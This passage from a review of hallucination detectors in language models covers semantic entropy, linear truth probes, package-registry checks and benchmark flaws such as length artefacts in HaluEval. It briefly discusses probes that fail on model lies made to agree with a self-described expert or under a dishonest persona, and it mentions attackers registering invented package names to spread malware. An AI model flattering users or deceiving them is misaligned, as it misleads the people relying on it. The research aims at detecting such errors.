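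The 2025 paper reports "prediction accuracy" of 18% to 53% for Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B. Asking the models in advance whether they were confident gave 0% to 5%. These can't be ordinary yes-or-no accuracies, since random guessing would get about 50%. They may be the share of hallucinations that the method predicted, in which case it missed more than half of them on nearly every task.

Still, unlike the other detectors, the forecast needs no labelled answers, except perhaps a few to set a threshold, and it can show which word in the question has too little effect on the model's answer. A user could then rephrase the question to emphasize that word.

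### Looking up package names

A program can check directly for invented software packages. It collects the package names from the model's code and looks each one up in the public registry. If a name isn't listed, users can't install the package from there. The check doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it works even when the model repeats the same invented name in all ten answers, which semantic entropy misses.

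The program has to look up the right names. A correct import can look invented if the package installs under another name, as happened in the first version of Churilov's study. Standard library modules and a company's private packages would also cause false alarms, because neither has to be in the public registry.

More seriously, the check stops working once somebody registers the name, which is what an attacker wants to do. An ordinary lookup would pass the 25 names from Churilov's collection that now have packages, at least one of which contains malware.

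Models repeat the package names they invent, so a dated list of those names could help close this gap. If a name was missing from the registry when models first recommended it and appeared there later, a tool could warn the programmer even though the package now exists. The list could be short, because the few names that all of Churilov's models invented accounted for a large share of the mentions. A list drawn from one set of prompts would probably catch a smaller share of the mentions on another set, and it would not help with rare names that only one model invents.

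A lookup also can't detect errors about packages that do exist. The model may recommend a real package that does something else, or call a function that the package doesn't have.

Few other subjects have a complete list of what exists, and a failed web search is weaker evidence that something is invented than a missing entry in a registry. When Claude searched the web to check names and dates for Obeso and colleagues, it missed about a fifth of the planted errors and marked some real entities as doubtful.

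### What each detector needs

| Detector | Labelled examples | Access needed | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | The model's answers | About ten answers per question, plus comparisons |
| Probe on the model's own hidden states | Thousands | Hidden states | Almost none |
| Grounding probe | About 15,000 | Text of the response and the supplied passages | One reading by a second model |
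| HalluSAE | About 1,400 | Hidden states and trained sparse autoencoders | Little |
| Overshadowing forecast | None or a few | Probabilities of the next token | One extra run for each word removed |
| Registry check | None | Names in the code and a complete registry | One lookup per name |

Someone who uses a closed model through a chat window can't run an ordinary probe on it, but could use semantic entropy, a grounding probe or a registry check. A company that runs its own model can add a linear probe at little cost once it has paid for the labels. Obeso and colleagues found that labels made for one model can be reused for another to some extent. A probe on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did about equally well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's labelled answers instead of Mistral's own.

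Detectors' reported scores don't give a reliable ranking. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B in Obeso's tests, but 0.72 for Gemma-2-9B in Chen's. The same method's score can differ by almost 0.2 between models and test designs, more than the gap between many competing detectors. Most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none of it comes from the frontier models of late 2026.

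Detectors that rely on different signals can work better together. Rathmayr and colleagues averaged their probe's score with the score from a program that uses only the text to mark unsupported passages. The average had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe and 0.864 for the program. The gain was largest on GPT-4's responses, where neither detector exceeded 0.81 alone and the average reached 0.87.

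A detector that uses few resources could also be used to select which claims to check with one that uses more. In the example report with 1,000 names and dates, Obeso's probe would flag 224 of them. Searching the web for only those would avoid more than three-quarters of the searches, but would leave 56 invented names and dates unchecked.

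## Which hallucinations escape detection?

Most detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that change between samples, low probabilities, or hidden states unlike those behind correct answers. A strong association can remove all of these signs, which may be why the detectors that Cheang and colleagues tested did so badly on associated hallucinations, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. The most regular falsehoods may be the hardest to catch. The best way to test this is to vary the strength of an association while keeping everything else the same.

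### Surnames and birthplaces

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They linked surnames to attributes, much as a real surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ (rho), which sets the strength of the link, a person gets the attribute assigned to their surname. Otherwise the attribute is drawn at random from all possible values.

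Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces. At ρ = 0, the surname doesn't help, so a guess about a stranger is right 1% of the time. At ρ = 0.9, the city assigned to the surname is the right guess about 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts about each. They then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data and of strangers, created by changing those people's middle names. For example, a model trained on texts about Gracie Tessa Howell might be asked about a Gracie Howell with a different middle name. The training data contained nothing about this second Gracie, so any city the model gave counted as a hallucination.

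The detectors had to separate the answers about strangers from those about known people. One used perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p* over the answer's tokens)

Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it gives every token 50%. The other detectors used the entropy of the next token, attention patterns or a linear probe on the hidden states.

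Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose. Most were unreliable at 0.9, where the models usually gave strangers the city assigned to their surname. In a similar test, the misleading clue was in the wording of the question rather than the surname. Perplexity's AUROC was about 1.0 without this clue and collapsed as the clue became stronger. The surname results also held for SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing model that Wang and colleagues trained further on the biographies and ordinary web text.

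The surname makes the model confident about unknown people, and it may also weaken the model's memory of known people. With 100 cities, a model that gives each city equal probability has an average loss of 4.6. At ρ = 0.9, relying on the surname alone would cut this to about 0.8, so learning each person's birthplace could reduce the loss by at most another 0.8 or so. The model's hidden states for known and unknown people may then hardly differ.

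### A false answer or a good guess?

In this experiment, a detector "fails" if it accepts a guess that would usually be right. At ρ = 0.9, the surname would give the right city for about 90% of new people created by the same process, so high confidence is reasonable. The answer is still unsupported, because the model has no information about this particular person, but that is a different problem from being confidently wrong most of the time.

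The same issue affects the mathematical part of the paper. Wang and colleagues study a simplified model that predicts +1 or −1. In some regions of the input, 99% of examples have the expected label, and elsewhere the labels are random. Where +1 is expected, the average label is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98. The detector flags a prediction if its absolute value is below a threshold, such as 0.5. Wang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, certain models that memorise every training example will still make predictions close to 0.98 for new examples in these regions. The detector will therefore accept these predictions, although 1% are wrong.

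A model could avoid this by memorising its training examples instead of learning general patterns. It would then be easy to tell when it faced something new, but the model would be useless beyond those examples. The proof covers kernel regression, which approximates extremely wide neural networks, so it is only a rough guide to real language models. Still, it shows that we shouldn't expect to remove these errors by removing associations, because the same associations produce many correct answers.

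### Refusal training and model size

Wang and colleagues also trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" to questions about people who were not in their training data. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer of these questions. They also answered fewer questions correctly about people who were in the data, almost entirely because they declined to answer. We would expect both changes if the models could no longer tell the two groups apart. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

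Training a model to decline questions about one attribute of unknown people didn't help it decline questions about their other attributes either, even when ρ was 0.

These models are tiny by current standards, so Wang and colleagues also tested existing ones, including GPT-5, a frontier model of 2025. They asked each model the SimpleQA questions ten times and took its most common answer to each. They estimated how strongly a question's subject is associated with the answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either.

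When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the correct one (0.0099).

As the overlap rose, models gave more consistent answers and reported higher confidence. These averages seem to include correct answers, so they don't show by themselves that models became more confident when wrong. The detection results are stronger evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, every detector got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the highest overlap. Wang and colleagues couldn't test probes on GPT-5 because its hidden states are private.

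### Do probes track truth?

A probe could avoid this problem if it detected truth rather than familiarity or confidence. Some researchers have proposed that models have a "truth direction", a direction in their hidden states that separates true statements from false ones on any subject. If so, a probe trained on trivia should also work on arithmetic.

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had three open models with up to 8 billion parameters answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology and mathematics. They trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the others. Probes transferred well among three sets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but in most other combinations they did much worse than a probe trained on the dataset being tested.

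The weights of a linear probe form a direction, so Azizian and colleagues compared the probes by cosine similarity. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal. That is too strong for the higher values, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal directions are 90 degrees apart. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of Qwen's hidden states, would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

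When the probes could use only a few of the numbers in the hidden state, most pairs of probes had less than 15% of the numbers they used in common. But as with the H-Neurons, two such probes can rely on different numbers that carry the same information.

Training a probe on more varied data didn't solve the problem. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. Combining the directions from the other six didn't produce a good probe for the seventh either. However, a single probe trained on all seven did almost as well as separate probes for each dataset.

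### General and specific directions

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both general and specific truth directions exist. They mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, using true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

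The same probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on that second kind scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. This suggests it had partly learned to recognise literal truth, but with the labels reversed. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them.

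Ying and colleagues also found a better way to compare probes. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every number in the hidden state equal importance, even if some barely vary. They use the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* instead:

cos(A, B) = **w**ₐᵀΣ**w**ᵦ / √(**w**ₐᵀΣ**w**ₐ × **w**ᵦᵀΣ**w**ᵦ)

The probes' weights are **w**ₐ and **w**ᵦ, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. Suppose one number has a variance of 100 and another, unrelated to it, has a variance of 0.01. Probe A has weights of 1 and 5, and probe B has weights of 1 and −5. Their ordinary cosine is −0.92, which makes them look like near opposites, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.995 because the second number varies too little to affect either probe's scores much.

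This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This isn't very surprising, because the measure is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a trivia probe gives biology answers nearly the same scores as a biology probe does, it will be nearly as accurate. We need a probe trained on the second dataset to calculate the measure, so we can't use the measure to forecast whether a detector will catch a new kind of error.

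Ying and colleagues separated general directions from specific ones by finding a direction that worked on all the datasets, removing it from the hidden states and repeating the process. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing the general directions, they could still train probes that were accurate on a single kind of statement but close to chance on the other kinds.

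### Can both results be right?

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. In both studies, a probe did well when its training data included the kind of example it was tested on, but could fail when that kind was missing, as with the seventh dataset or the lies told to please a user.

The researchers disagree about what the success of joint training means. Ying and colleagues take it as evidence of a general truth direction. However, a jointly trained probe could also work when the model has no common representation of truth. If truth about trivia affected only one number in the hidden state and truth about arithmetic affected only another, a probe that adds the two numbers could work on both subjects. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their separate probes together worked about as well as joint training, which fits this explanation.

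The transfer between Ying's five kinds of statement is better evidence that something is shared, because each probe was trained on only one kind. Google's Gemini wrote four of the five sets, so its style of writing false statements could have helped the probes transfer. That style can't easily explain the transfer to ethical judgements, which came from an older dataset. Azizian's models were also much smaller than Ying's, and their tasks included multi-step mathematics problems.

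Changing the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave a different result again. Shifting them along most of the specific directions slightly favoured right answers over wrong ones, multiplying the odds by about 1.05 on average. Shifting them along the general direction lowered the odds, multiplying them by about 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that is useful for monitoring a model but isn't part of how the model chooses its answers.

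### Near-perfect scores

Some detectors score so high that they seem to miss no errors. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, June 2026) reported an AUROC of at least 0.997 for its probes on HaluEval-QA, a set of questions with supporting passages. The table compares the probes with three other methods. EigenScore measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers, and attention entropy measures how widely the last token spreads its attention.

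| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Attention entropy, first layer | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| EigenScore | 0.529 | 0.439 | 0.491 |
| Similarity in meaning of five answers | 0.489 | 0.465 | 0.522 |

The two sampling methods could not do better than chance in this test because their scores didn't depend on the answers being judged. Aiersilan gave each model a question followed by either the right answer or the false one from the dataset, not an answer the model had written. The probe used that answer, but the sampling methods used only the question and measured how much the model's own answers varied. Since each question came with one right and one false answer, a sampling method would give both the same score on average, for an AUROC of about 0.5. Aiersilan acknowledges that the two types of detector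 measure different things.

The probes had an easier task than it appears, because length alone could help them tell false answers from right ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote the false answers in HaluEval, and *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that these answers tend to be longer than the right ones.

A probe could do even better by recognising other features of ChatGPT's style. Aiersilan's probes read the hidden state at the last token of the answer. If most false answers are full sentences and most right ones are bare names, the final punctuation mark could identify many of the false ones. The strong result from the first layer's attention also suggests a superficial clue, since the model has hardly processed the text at that layer. Aiersilan suggests instead that when the passage supports the answer, attention concentrates on the relevant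 part. Matching the false answers to the right ones in length and style would help decide between these explanations.

Aiersilan's perfect scores on a set of simple facts are also doubtful. The set's 400 statements draw on only 78 facts, such as the capital of France, so the same facts must appear several times, probably in both the training and test data.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their probe on two versions of HaluEval. It scored 0.96 on the usual version, where the prompt contained both the right and the false answer, and 0.62 on a more realistic version, where Llama-3.3-70B wrote its own answers. The size of the drop is uncertain because another table in the paper gives 0.64 for the same probe trained and tested on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report 0.98 for a method that only compares texts, but its formula uses the reference answer, which would make the right answers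 easy to identify.

Other datasets share HaluEval's problem. In 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial documents, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that the false answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35.0. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the leading detector's success on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on supplied passages, came from a misleading correlation in the data. Once this correlation was controlled for, the best methods did no better than linear probes. On unfamiliar datasets, all the methods examined were close to random.

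Length can be a real sign of error, though, rather than an artefact. *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers also tended to be longer when Mistral generated them itself, and that simple measures of length often matched more elaborate detectors. But a detector that relies on length will miss a short, confident falsehood such as "Chicago".

### A fairer test

In a fair test, the model should write the answers itself. *CHORD* (2026) does this with HaluEval, hiding the false answer from the model and using it only for grading. Testing on supplied text still makes sense for a tool that checks what others have written, as Obeso's entity probes can.

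Researchers should also report results separately for each cause of error. For example, they could compare false answers about famous people with correct answers about equally famous people, so that a detector couldn't succeed by recognising obscure names. They should also separately score errors on questions the model can otherwise answer correctly. Comparing a probe with simple detectors that use only the answer's length or the subject's popularity would show how much the probe adds, and testing it on a new dataset would show whether it generalises.

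The test should also include subjects that the model can't have read about. Wang's strangers meet this condition, but they have no biographies, so the test can't distinguish a lucky guess from a false one. If the researchers gave each stranger a birthplace and kept it out of the training data, they could compare four cases:

| | Birthplace fits the surname | Birthplace doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
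| Person in the training data | The model can recall or guess it | The model has to recall it |
| Person not in the training data | A guess from the surname is right | A guess from the surname is wrong |

A good detector would catch the errors about known people whose birthplaces don't fit their surnames, since the model could have learned these facts. For unknown people, no detector could use the model's hidden states to tell right guesses from wrong ones, because the name is the model's only information. At most, a detector could recognise that the person is unknown and flag all the guesses, right or wrong.
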